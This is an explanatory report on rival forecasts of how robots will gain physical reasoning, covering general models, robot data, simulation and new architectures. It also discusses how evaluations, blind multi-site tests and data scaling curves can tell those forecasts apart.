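# Observations that would tell rival forecasts of AI physical reasoning apart

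## The four forecasts and the terms they use

Physical reasoning means working out where things are, how they will move and what an action will do to them. People use it without noticing when they pack a suitcase or catch a sliding plate, but engineers have found it hard to give to machines. Computers beat the best chess players decades before any robot could clear up an unfamiliar kitchen. Roboticists call this reversal of what people find easy and hard "Moravec's paradox".

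Robots that handle objects now work in laboratories and warehouses, but they fail too often for most other places, and researchers disagree about what will make them reliable. The general-model forecast is that larger general-purpose models, the kind that already handle text and images, will provide most of the missing reliability with little or no training on robots. The robot-data forecast is that progress depends on large amounts of recorded physical interaction. The simulation forecast is that experience in simulated worlds will supply most of what real recordings cannot. The new-architecture forecast is that present models lack something structural, usually identified as a learned model that predicts how the world will respond, and that making them bigger will not supply it. The disagreement intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that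 can steer robot arms directly, though slowly.

### Answering questions and moving objects

Physical reasoning takes two forms, and people often offer evidence of one as evidence of the other. A system can answer questions, such as which of two boxes in a photograph is nearer the door or whether a stack of plates will fall. It can also act, for example by steering an arm that puts the plates away. An answer is right or wrong once, but an action has to stay right while the scene changes, and the tolerances are small. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025) that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

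Early on, planning a physical task and controlling a robot's movements were separate problems. In April 2022, researchers at Google released SayCan, in which a language model broke a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps like getting a rag and going to the spill. Other software had to produce the movements, which proved to be the bigger bottleneck, as Kai Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Astra has narrowed the gap between the two. At its launch, OpenAI showed three-dimensional models that Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission, which made people wonder whether it could also control a robot. However, skill at depicting the world does not necessarily carry over to robot control. Wang Qian, founder of the Chinese company X Square Robot, pointed out at a Shanghai conference that video generators have become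 very good without directly improving robot control, as 胡 (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra降维打击具身智能？* for the business news service Yicai.

### From sensor readings to movement

A policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. It runs in a loop in which cameras and joint sensors register the current state, the policy outputs the next movement, and the robot makes it.

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Google researchers built the first, RT-2, in 2023. They started with a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Given a written instruction and a camera image, the trained model output the gripper's position and rotation as a string of numbers. Williams notes that the largest version produced only one to three commands a second. Later designs split the work between modules.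 Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist who co-founded Physical Intelligence, described the company's π0 model to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (September 2025). A vision encoder attached to an open language model from Google processes the camera images. The model can then write out intermediate steps, such as picking up the dish and then the sponge. A separate module, the action expert, turns the result into continuous movement, because skilled handling needs faster and more precise output than word-like units allow.

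Developers first pretrain these models on broad data, before anyone has picked a particular job for the robot. They then add task-specific data, which are demonstrations of the job under test. Demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. Pretraining can use far more data than the later stage. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist published trials in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that used up to 270,000 hours of pretraining data and as little as 5.6 hours of task-specific data.

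"Zero-shot" describes a test on something that was absent from training, so the term is clear only when that thing is named. If a robot has practised folding thousands of shirts and then folds one in a home it has never seen, the test is zero-shot for the home but not for the task. Levine told Ryan Peterman in *Sergey Levine*, a 2026 interview, that his company's models generally still need data from the robot they will run on, so they are not zero-shot for the robot. In a later essay, Generalist (2026) sets a long-term goal of handling whole categories of tasks with no task-specific data. The company's nearer milestone is a success rate above 99% after roughly one hour of robot data for the task.

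A world model instead predicts what happens next, often given an action, so that a planner can compare the likely results of several movements before the robot makes one. A world action model predicts future video or states together with the actions that produce them.

### Scaling up general-purpose models

Holders of the general-model forecast think the bottleneck is general intelligence. In their view, a model that can reason about three dimensions and notice its own mistakes already has most of what a robot needs, and the rest is an interface to the arm. Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, gives an example in 硅谷101's *Agent、机器人与制药，谁先被GPT-6 Astra改写？*, a podcast transcript from October 2026. When Astra bumped an arm into the table, it concluded that the table was rather high and lifted the arm further on the next attempt. Xu had not seen earlier robot models or language models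 turn reflection into movement in this way. He credits an understanding of three-dimensional space, and he limits the claim to tasks in which nothing else is moving. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, goes further, telling Williams it was "totally possible to have one large model" for both reasoning and action.

According to a transcript of an investor call that circulated in China, Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, put language models first in the order of development, followed by step-by-step reasoning, agents, continual learning and self-improvement. He put robots last because mature AI could by then help to develop them, and said that anyone who started with robots would face bitter work. By October 2026 he was reportedly meeting robotics founders, and 虎嗅网's *王兴兴低估了AI，梁文锋开始重估机器人* (2026) treats that as a sign that he was becoming less committed to this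 order.

Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, has revised his forecast of when robots will have a "ChatGPT moment". He defined that moment in March 2026 as completing 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, according to 天天值得买's *王兴兴GTC最新演讲* (2026). On 20 August he said it was two or three years away at best and five to ten at worst. On 12 October, after Astra, he shortened the best case to one or two years. He said GPT-7, which he expects next year, might solve the problem completely, and that his biggest mistake in more than a decade had been believing in AI too little. Ten days later he said one or two years, or perhaps two or three, according to 界面's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026).

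Wang has only partly changed his mind. At the same October event, he said data from real robots was still critical for the last few centimetres of a movement and for raising success rates (reported in 胡, 2026, *“GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？*). He also sells robot bodies, which become more valuable whoever builds the better model.

How far Astra supports the forecast depends on what OpenAI trained it on. Wang Qian says that OpenAI had bought robot data in bulk and included some of it in Astra's training, which would make Astra's skill with robot arms unsurprising. He runs a competitor, and in Hu's account he cites no document. 硅谷101 observes that OpenAI's launch report did not mention robots, so the report neither confirms nor contradicts his claim. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, raised a different objection, telling Williams that Astra is too slow and reacts too poorly to sudden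 changes to take over the field. Astra is also far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot that lost its internet connection would need a smaller model of its own.

### Recording more physical interaction

Goldberg expresses the shortage of robot data in years. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train the large vision-language models of 2025. Robots need video paired with motion commands, and when he wrote in August 2025, the largest reported collection held about one year of it. At that rate, he remarks, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years. He made the same case in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

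The number quickly became dated. Generalist's 270,000 hours come to about 31 years, and in November 2025 the company was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 1,700 years, which is still hopeless but nearly sixty times faster than Goldberg's rate. Its total passed half a million hours in 2026. Levine told Patel that his company's data was one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the datasets developers use to train models on images and text together. The gap therefore ranges from tenfold to more than a thousandfold, depending on what one counts, and Levine acknowledges that nobody knows how much of it has to close. He would rather ask how much data a robot needs before it can start useful work, because from then on the work itself produces data.

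Goldberg wants to reach that point by combining learned models with hand-built modules for geometry and control, an approach he calls good old-fashioned engineering, so that robots can do commercially useful work early. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He accepts that learned models will eventually succeed without the hand-built modules and disputes only the date.

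Levine expects a model that has already controlled robots to get more out of video, web data and simulators than a model that meets those sources first. Similarly, someone who watches a year of sport on television will learn more from it if he knows beforehand that he is going to play tennis, because he will know what to look for. Levine told Peterman that people who want to begin with YouTube and add robot data on top have it the wrong way round. When Patel asked him for a median date for a robot that could run a house, he said "I think five is a good median", meaning five years, or 2030. That robot would have to follow one set of instructions for six months or a year, covering dinner at six, laundry on Saturdays and a weekly check on the shopping. In May 2026 he was still making the case for real-world data to Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical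 AI*.

Proponents of this forecast disagree about how predictable progress is. Generalist reports that error falls along a regular curve as pretraining data grow. Levine told Peterman that robotics does not yet scale predictably and that developers are still finding out what to scale. He gave the example of a robot that welds a million car parts a month, which produces plenty of data but learns little except welding.

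### Practising in simulation

A simulator is a program that computes how a virtual robot and its surroundings would move. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at the chipmaker NVIDIA, made the case for simulators in his May 2025 talk, *The Physical Turing Test*. A real robot produces at most 24 hours of data a day, and far less in practice because operators tire, while a simulator can run thousands of virtual robots at once and faster than real time. On this view, the bottleneck is how quickly robots can gather experience in the real world.

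In sim-to-real transfer, a real robot uses skills learned in a simulator. Goldberg grants that this already works for flying, walking and even backflips, but he argues that handling objects is harder to simulate. It depends on shifting contacts, slight deformations and friction from microscopic surface irregularities, which are all hard to measure and model, so the simulations look realistic but are physically wrong.

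Levine objects more generally that experience a system generates for itself lets it rehearse and compare alternatives but adds no information about the world. People have to supply that information, either by writing the simulator's equations or by training it on real recordings. He still thinks robot models will benefit from simulators once real data have given them the right grounding. Trainee pilots already have a similar grounding, and benefit from simulators, because they know they will go on to fly a real aeroplane.

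According to Xu, Astra can rebuild a laboratory or an office as a simulated scene from a few photographs, which used to take many images and a lot of manual correction. This makes simulated rooms easier to build, but by itself it does little to address Goldberg's complaint about friction.

### Changing the architecture

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published the best-known version of the new-architecture forecast in June 2022, in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He proposed a machine that uses a learned world model to predict the outcomes of possible actions and then chooses among those actions. The world model would predict an abstract description of the scene and leave out details that don't affect the outcome.

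Levine does not share the forecast, but he explains why the details are a problem. Predicting everything a camera sees through a window would involve both how pedestrians behave in crowds and how water droplets move in clouds, and one could spend decades studying either without getting to the other. Text avoids this problem because people have already reduced it to what they care about. LeCun would change what the model predicts, while Levine relies on the robot's task to determine which details matter. Levine also doubts that an explicit world model is essential. A robot has to compare the outcomes of different actions, and he thinks any mechanism that makes the comparison is enough. More broadly, he told Peterman that the existing pieces "are actually very good puzzle pieces" and that he saw no need to start over.

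Rodney Brooks, who has built robots since the 1970s and co-founded several companies that sell them, is a useful case because his views don't fit any of the four forecasts well. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argued that the great successes of learning from raw data relied on structure that engineers had built in. Speech recognition starts from sound cut into short frames and frequency bands, image recognition uses networks designed to treat a cat the same way wherever it appears in the picture, and language models learn from words already split into useful parts. He says there is nothing comparable for touch, because nobody has developed a technology to record, store and replay it. He cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds, but needed four times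 as long when her fingertips were anaesthetised.

Someone who holds the robot-data forecast could answer this first objection, which is about data, with better gloves and sensors. Brooks's second objection is that a policy maps current sensor readings to current actions, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. A robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. A Tsinghua team has since raised Astra's success rate by feeding it touch readings as images, without retraining anything. This result supports Brooks on the value of touch but weakens the case that using it takes a new kind of model.

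Others want separate models for robots because robots need faster responses. Chen Boyuan, founder of a Chinese start-up, said in September 2026 that a 100-millisecond delay goes unnoticed in a chat window but can span three control cycles on a real machine. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) quotes him as concluding that physical AI needs its own foundation model.

### Mixed systems and changed minds

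Few working systems follow a single route. π0 starts as a general vision-language model and is then trained on robot data. Levine's colleagues have also added a step that resembles a world model, in which the system generates an image of the next milestone and then derives the movements from it. With that step, one type of arm folded a T-shirt even though the training data contained no examples of that arm folding shirts. Generalist instead trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, arguing that vision-language training is a "crutch" while robot data are scarce. But it has also spent more than a year combining ideas from VLAs and world models, and it describes GEN-1 as neither. At the October event where Wang Xingxing spoke, Xiang Shaoqing, co-founder of the robot company Sharpa, described a training sequence that starts with recordings of people, moves to practice in simulation,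 and ends with real robots to correct what the simulator got wrong.

When a general model and a simulator are used together, it is hard to tell which deserves credit for the result. 数智前线 reports that a student gave Astra a single instruction and left it for a day and a half in Isaac Lab, an NVIDIA simulator, where it trained a policy that makes a robot hand spin a pen. The general model did the engineering and the simulator supplied the experience, so both camps can claim the result. Fan's one quoted reaction to Astra is also hard to assign to either camp. He wrote that his laboratory had put Astra behind its existing robot framework and had taken every benchmark to about 99% overnight. He was praising a general model there, but without retracting anything he had said in favor of simulation.

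Of the people named here, Wang Xingxing has changed his forecast most clearly since Astra, and Liang may be changing his priorities. The statements by Levine, Goldberg, Brooks and LeCun all predate Astra. In a poll of more than a hundred researchers at IROS, a large robotics conference that ran from late September into October 2026, about a third agreed that robotics research was over, but the largest group regarded large models as a tool.

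The dates are hard to compare because each refers to a different event. Wang's threshold is 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, so a robot could meet it and still be unable to do one household job in five. Levine's forecast requires a robot housekeeper that can manage for months with little supervision, and Brooks's requires a humanoid that makes money. A robot could meet Wang's threshold in 2028 without settling either of the other two forecasts.

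## What the forecasts disagree about, and when an observation can decide between them

People with different forecasts can watch the same robot and each feel confirmed. Levine saw something similar after he published an essay arguing that substitutes such as simulation and human video can supplement real robot data but cannot replace it. Quite a few readers told him the point was obvious, but he wrote in the comments that about half of them thought it was obviously right and the other half obviously wrong.

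A crux is a question on which the forecasts differ and whose answer would change someone's forecast. Five cruxes cover most of the disagreement.

### The five cruxes

Forecasters disagree about whether training on text and images teaches a model how to handle objects, such as where to grip a mug and how hard. Few people doubt that such a model can recognise the mug and work out that it belongs on the shelf. If the training also teaches handling, each new general-purpose model should control robots better than the last, even if its developers add no robot data.

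More recorded physical data usually raises a robot's success rate at first. The forecasts disagree about whether the gains continue until the robot fails only once in a thousand attempts, or stop while it still fails once in ten, which is far too often for a robot that handles glasses.

The forecasts disagree about whether recordings of people can replace robot data. Video of people cooking and cleaning is cheap and plentiful, but it does not record force, and human hands differ from robot grippers. A precise answer would give the number of hours of human video that help a robot as much as one hour of teleoperation. According to *What Matters* (2026), a survey of more than 200 robot-learning papers, no controlled study had measured that number by June.

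The forecasts disagree about whether skills involving physical contact that are learned in simulation will transfer to the real world. Walking skills already do, so the disagreement is mainly about using hands for tasks such as inserting a plug or folding a towel.

The forecasts disagree about whether a model learns more from the same data if it is also trained to predict. Suppose two models receive the same recordings. One learns only to copy the movements, while the other also learns to predict what will happen next. The first can do well by memorising which movement goes with which scene. In theory, the second has to keep track of the objects, so it should cope better when somebody moves them.

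Few forecasters have answered all five questions in public. The answers below follow from their broader arguments, and individuals may differ.

| Crux | General-model forecast | Robot-data forecast | Simulation forecast | New-architecture forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does skill transfer from general training to movement? | Yes, most of it | Understanding does; precise movement mostly does not | Enough to plan tasks and build simulators | Little, however large the model |
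| Does success keep rising with physical data? | Yes, but robots will need little of it | Yes, if the data are varied | Yes, but too slowly and expensively | Only up to a plateau |
| Can recordings of people replace robot data? | Largely, as part of general training | No, but they help a model that already has robot data | Partly; simulated practice supplies the rest | Largely, if the model learns to predict from them |
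| Does simulated contact carry over to real contact? | No firm answer | Poorly, unless real data come first | Yes, well enough for most tasks | Poorly from hand-written simulators; learned ones may do better |
| Does predictive training learn more from equal data? | No, or too little to matter at scale | Perhaps a little | No firm answer | Yes, by a wide margin |

All four forecasts allow for some improvement from more physical data, so a report of improvement does little to separate them. A plateau would separate them better, as would steady improvement far past the point where people had expected a plateau. Some results bear on only some of the forecasts. If simulated contact turned out not to carry over to the real world, that would seriously weaken the simulation forecast but leave the general-model forecast unaffected.

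### How far a result should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation separates two forecasts. It is the probability of the observation if one forecast is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. A ratio of 1 means the observation does not help choose between them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives each of the four forecasts a 25% chance, and a robot then passes a test. The probability of a pass is 0.6 if the first forecast is right and 0.2 if any of the others is, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying each forecast's 25% by the probability of a pass under that forecast gives 0.15 for the first and 0.05 for each of the others, or 0.30 in total. Dividing by the total raises the first forecast to 50% and lowers the others to about 17% each. If the robot had failed, which has a probability of 0.4 under the first forecast and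 0.8 under each of the others, the first forecast would have dropped to about 14%.

Now suppose the probabilities of a pass are 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7. The same calculation gives 27%, 23%, 27% and 23%, so no forecast's probability changes by as much as two percentage points. A video of a robot folding laundry is often this kind of observation, because people in every camp now expect somebody to manage it.

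Several results can add up. If the tests are independent, a second pass with a ratio of 3 would take the first forecast from 50% to 75%, and a third would take it to 90%. Three videos of one robot in one room are closer to a single observation than to three independent tests.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one forecast is right, but more than one could be. A reliable robot might need a large general model, a lot of robot data and practice in simulation. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence expect progress from scaling diverse data and model capacity together. The percentages could instead apply to a narrower question, such as which ingredient will account for most of the improvement, but the result would still be only a rough guide. It is more useful to ask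 how surprised each camp would have been by an observation.

### What weakens an observation

It is hard to tell which part of a mixed system caused an improvement, especially when developers change the base model, the module that produces movements, the data and the later stages of training all at once. *What Matters* calls such combined changes "bundled interventions". The improvement may even come from a part that none of the four forecasts is about. For example, one team changed how OpenVLA, an existing VLA, learns and outputs its movements. With the same training data, the model's average success rate on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

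Generated data cause a similar problem. MimicGen, a program that adapts recorded movements to new scenes and object positions, turned about 200 human demonstrations into 50,000. If a policy learns well from the generated demonstrations, both the robot-data camp and the simulation camp can claim the success.

High scores on LIBERO were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Each task has one scene and one instruction, so a policy can pass by memorising the movement that goes with the scene. Researchers built LIBERO-PRO to change the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and models that had scored above 90% fell to zero. Some made the same grasp even after the researchers swapped the target for an irrelevant object. A model from any of the four routes could have earned the original score by memorising movements.

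Undisclosed training data can make an observation much weaker evidence. Astra's success with robot arms is an example, because Wang Qian claims that its training included robot data. The invented probabilities of that success are 0.6 under the general-model forecast and 0.2 under the others. Suppose there is an even chance that Astra's training included enough robot data to make success equally probable, at 0.6, under every forecast. The probability under the other forecasts then averages 0.4, and the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. The general-model forecast's probability rises from 25% to 33%, instead of to 50%.

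A company that films fifty attempts and publishes the best one has shown that its robot can do the task, but not how often it succeeds. The company has also chosen the task, the objects and the room, and small changes to a room can greatly affect the results. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganised, the policy was tested again from the same starting positions and failed all eight times. A developer that tests only in its own laboratory may never discover such a weakness.

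Developers who run the tests can also favour their own models without meaning to. NVIDIA staff run the leaderboard for *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, and when they added a new NVIDIA model, it took first place. Chris Paxton, in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, finds this unsurprising. He still considers in-house testing a gold standard in many ways, because entrants cannot submit their own results, but he sees a drawback in that the staff can test only a few models.

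Partial credit can make an unreliable robot look competent. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that picked up two spatulas and flipped a pancake in all 23 trials, but it usually failed to lift the pancake afterwards and finished the whole task only four times, a full-task success rate of 17%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) argues that graded scores can separate two policies with fewer trials, which matters when every trial takes a person's time. But the forecasts are about reliability, so full-task success is the better test of them.

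Almost any result can seem to fit a forecast after the fact. A signpost guards against this because it is a measurable result, stated in advance, that is more likely under one forecast than another. For example, *What Matters* argues that more demonstrations of the same kind will not stop policies from memorising scenes. It says this claim would be refuted if such demonstrations closed the LIBERO-PRO gap without any change in what the training rewards.

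Success also has to be defined in advance. Three of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over as it put it down. Two called it a failure and the third called it a success. The team now recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and somebody else apply them.

### Why a matched comparison tells more than a leaderboard

In a matched comparison, two systems differ in one ingredient but otherwise have the same data, size and testing, so any gap in their results must come from that ingredient or from chance. A leaderboard ranks finished systems that may differ in everything. For example, π0.5, a successor to π0, has stayed near the top of some leaderboards while newer models have come and gone. Paxton attributes this partly to its tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data, which many newer entrants have not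 managed to collect. He may well be right, which would favour the robot-data forecast, but π0.5 also differs from its rivals in architecture and training method, so its rank cannot confirm his explanation.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) tested the value of broad pretraining more directly. The team kept the architecture fixed and compared policies trained on about 1,700 hours of varied demonstrations before learning a particular task with policies that learned the task from scratch. Pretraining helped overall in 1,800 real-world trials, which were run in random order with evaluators who did not know which policy was running.

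The Toyota team puts more weight on the difference between policies than on either success rate, because anyone can raise a success rate by choosing an easier task. It aimed for tasks that policies would complete about half the time, which leaves room for one policy to score well above or below another. Chance still affects the results, because with 50 trials, which the team ran for each real-world task and condition, a success rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

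Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, compared 89 policies that shared an architecture but differed in their training data and the order in which they used it. Their work on human video shows how easily a comparison can mislead. One method converts video into "latent actions", a compressed code for what changes between frames. Policies that trained on this code first did better on unfamiliar tasks, but they had also done more training. Lin and colleagues therefore added the same stage to a policy already trained with plenty of robot data and computing power, and the benefit disappeared. Written descriptions of human video did help, so the result counts against only one way of using the recordings.

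The result of a matched comparison may hold only at the scale of the experiment. Lin and colleagues built on a vision-language model with three billion parameters. A supporter of the general-model forecast can fairly reply that a far larger model might behave differently, and few groups could afford to train 89 versions of one.

In mid-2026, some of the questions that divide the forecasts still lacked the right experiment. *What Matters* found no study that isolated the effect of predictive training on a robot's ability to cope with change. It proposes training two policies of equal size on identical data, also training one of them to predict the results of actions, and testing both under changes absent from training. The survey rates the cost as low.

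### Blind tests at many sites

An evaluator who wants one policy to win may make its setup slightly easier. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions that is meant to prevent this. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies and receives only the addresses of the computers that run them, not their names. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction, runs the first policy, restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

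Both policies run on the same robot, with the same objects and lighting, so these affect the comparison much less than they would if two laboratories tested one policy each. Evaluators also choose their own tasks, which makes it hard for developers to prepare for them in advance. To compare more than two policies, laboratories can use the procedure in *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), which runs every policy from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving on to the next arrangement. Gradual changes, such as robot wear or operator fatigue, then affect all the policies about equally.

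The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking. It gives each policy an ability score, and the probability that A beats B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. The formula ignores task difficulty, but two policies will look alike on a task that neither can do, so Atreya and colleagues added terms for difficulty. To check the ranking from their 612 paired comparisons, they had evaluators run all seven policies on every task, which took 4,284 trials. The paired ranking came closer to the ranking from these exhaustive trials than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did.

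NVIDIA says that RoboLab's simulated rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's, which gives its in-house results some outside support. However, this is not evidence for the simulation forecast, because the policies in the original study had trained only on real recordings and were then tested in the simulator.

RoboArena relied on volunteers, which caused trouble as its rankings became more valuable. Paxton reports that some teams signed up to assess policies but often did not complete all their assigned comparisons. He treats this as a form of benchmark hacking. The leaderboard now marks models with too few trials for a confident ranking.

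For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) employed up to 30 full-time operators and collected 5,699 blind comparisons between 17 September and 28 October 2026, at 124 sites including homes, food courts and factories. They tested five VLAs and three general-purpose models, including Astra. In a separate track, each VLA received the same 100 demonstrations of a task before the test. This makes the comparison fairer but not fully matched, because the VLAs still differed in pretraining and architecture.

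The best VLA often differed between the two tracks. On the Franka, a research-grade robot arm, π0.5 came last of the five without task-specific data and first with it. The tracks also used different tasks and starting versions of the models, so Nguyen and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to adaptation alone. Still, anyone who cites a leaderboard to support a forecast needs to say which kind of ability it measured.

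Other groups accept less variety in return for more control. *RoboDojo* (2026) gives developers remote access to standardised robots and uses fixed procedures to reset the scene. A non-profit foundation maintains its leaderboard. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies efficient ways to vary individual factors, which is difficult in RoboArena because evaluators change the whole scene between comparisons. Earlier studies of this kind found that policies are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting positions than to lighting or background.

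A blind test may still be run by people who helped build the models it tests. Karl Pertsch helped lead RoboArena and was first author of the paper behind the strongest policy in its first ranking. Five of RoboColosseum's authors had helped build MolmoAct2, one of the VLAs it tested. Concealing the names keeps an evaluator from favouring a model, but the organisers still choose the robots and the training data. For two of RoboColosseum's robots, the VLAs in the open track had trained on datasets from the MolmoAct2 project.

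Blinding may also be incomplete when the systems being compared are very different. Astra is slow enough that an experienced operator might recognise it from its pauses. A blind test also does not reveal what Astra was trained on, so even a fair win over the VLAs would not show that its skill came from general training.

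## How robot skill grows with more demonstration data

The case for the robot-data forecast depends on whether robots keep failing less often as their training data grow. If failures fall at a steady rate, a company can estimate how many more recordings it needs and pay for them.

### Reading a scaling curve

Researchers measure a scaling curve by training one model several times on larger and larger samples of the same dataset. They test each version under the same conditions and plot its error against the amount of data. They then fit a formula to the points, often a power law with a floor:

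error = a × N^(−b) + c

Here N is the amount of data, counted in demonstrations, hours or training environments. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how quickly the error falls. The floor, c, is the error that would remain no matter how much data of that kind the model had.

Suppose a robot fails in 40% of its trials and its owner will accept 1%. With no floor, reaching that target takes 40^(1/b) times as much data, because the error must shrink by a factor of 40. That is 40 times as much if b is 1, 1,600 times if b is 0.5, and 2.56 million times if b is 0.25. A floor below 1% increases the data needed. If the floor is 0.5%, more data can reduce only the other 39.5 percentage points, which must shrink to 0.5, a factor of 79. The robot then needs about 6,200 times as much data if b is 0.5. If the floor is 1% or more, no amount of data is enough.

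Published values of b are mostly low. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, searched 327 papers for scaling experiments and fitted this formula to those with at least three measurements. The mean b for data was 0.276 overall, 0.389 on familiar tasks and 0.155 on unfamiliar ones. At the overall mean, going from 40% to 1% would take about 640,000 times the data. These estimates are rough, because the experiments typically covered only a tenfold range of data and often had just two or three points. A formula with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points that fall and then flatten, so a close fit is weak evidence about what happens with more data.

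### More places or more repetitions

The best-known measurements on real robots date from October 2024. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked what a policy for a single task needs to work in new places with new objects. People recorded the demonstrations using a hand-held gripper with a camera, so they could work in many rooms without moving a robot. The main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad.

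The team varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations separately. It then tested the policies blind on a robot arm in eight new environments, in shuffled order and from identical starting positions. The project used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials.

Varying the environments and objects helped far more than repeating demonstrations with the same ones. A policy trained on about 450 pouring demonstrations scored 0.59 out of 1 when they came from four environments, each with its own bottle and mug, and 0.77 when they came from 32. Repetition soon stopped helping. When the team raised the number of demonstrations from 200 to 6,400 across the same 16 environments and 64 sets of objects, the pouring score started at 0.76, peaked at 0.80 and ended at 0.73.

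Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. They tried this on two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon. In new environments with new objects, policies trained on each task succeeded in 85% of trials at pouring, 92.5% with the mouse, 87.5% with towels and 90% with chargers. Each percentage comes from 40 trials, and in one room the pouring policy succeeded in only two of five. The bottle stayed capped, so the robot never had to cope with moving water.

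Going from 90% to 99% takes much more data. Lin and colleagues fitted power laws to the gap between each policy's score and a perfect score, and found values of b between 0.47 and 0.84. For the mouse task, their formula predicts a score of 0.99 after training on 1,191 environments, each with its own object, which is 37 times as many as they had. Because the score includes partial credit, 0.99 would not mean 99% full-task success. They also left the floor out of the formula because they judged that six data points were too few to estimate it, though they accept that one probably exists.

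In a later study, *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained policies to throw away or fetch a named object and varied the number of object types in training from one to sixteen. Of the several curve shapes they compared, an exponential fitted best on both tasks. A curve with a floor also fitted better than a plain power law, though only barely on the fetching task. Several formulas can agree over a range this short and still yield very different predictions for the next thousand objects.

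Lin and colleagues' results also depended on general visual training. Their pouring policy scored 0.90 when its image-processing part had already been trained on ordinary images, and 0.03 when that part started from scratch. Enlarging this part raised the score from 0.66 to 0.90, but enlarging the part that produces movements did not help. The curve therefore shows the effect of adding robot data to a good vision model, which gives some support to the general-model forecast.

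### Pretraining on many tasks

A general-purpose robot cannot rely on 1,600 demonstrations for every task. Developers hope broad pretraining will reduce the number each new task needs, so they also measure how performance changes as the pretraining data grow and the task-specific data stay the same.

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with GO-1, a robot model from the Chinese company AgiBot. The company's dataset has more than a million demonstrations, all from one type of robot. They drew three samples, each a tenth of the dataset, pretrained a separate version of the model on each, and then trained every version on the same demonstrations of four test tasks. The average score was 0.33 with a sample that had few settings, 0.36 with a sample of the tasks most relevant to the test, and 0.46 with a random sample of the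 whole dataset. The random sample gave the best result even though fewer of its recordings contained the skills under test. This extends Lin and colleagues' finding about variety from single tasks to pretraining.

Increasing only the number of demonstrations produced smaller gains. GO-1 scored 0.28 without pretraining, 0.47 after 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 after 250,000 and 0.58 after a million. The remaining gap shrinks regularly, following a power law very closely (correlation −0.99), but the exponent b is only 0.08. At that rate, halving the gap would take almost 6,000 times as much data. This exponent is not directly comparable with Lin and colleagues' 0.47 to 0.84, because they counted environments for one task, while Shi and colleagues counted demonstrations across many tasks.

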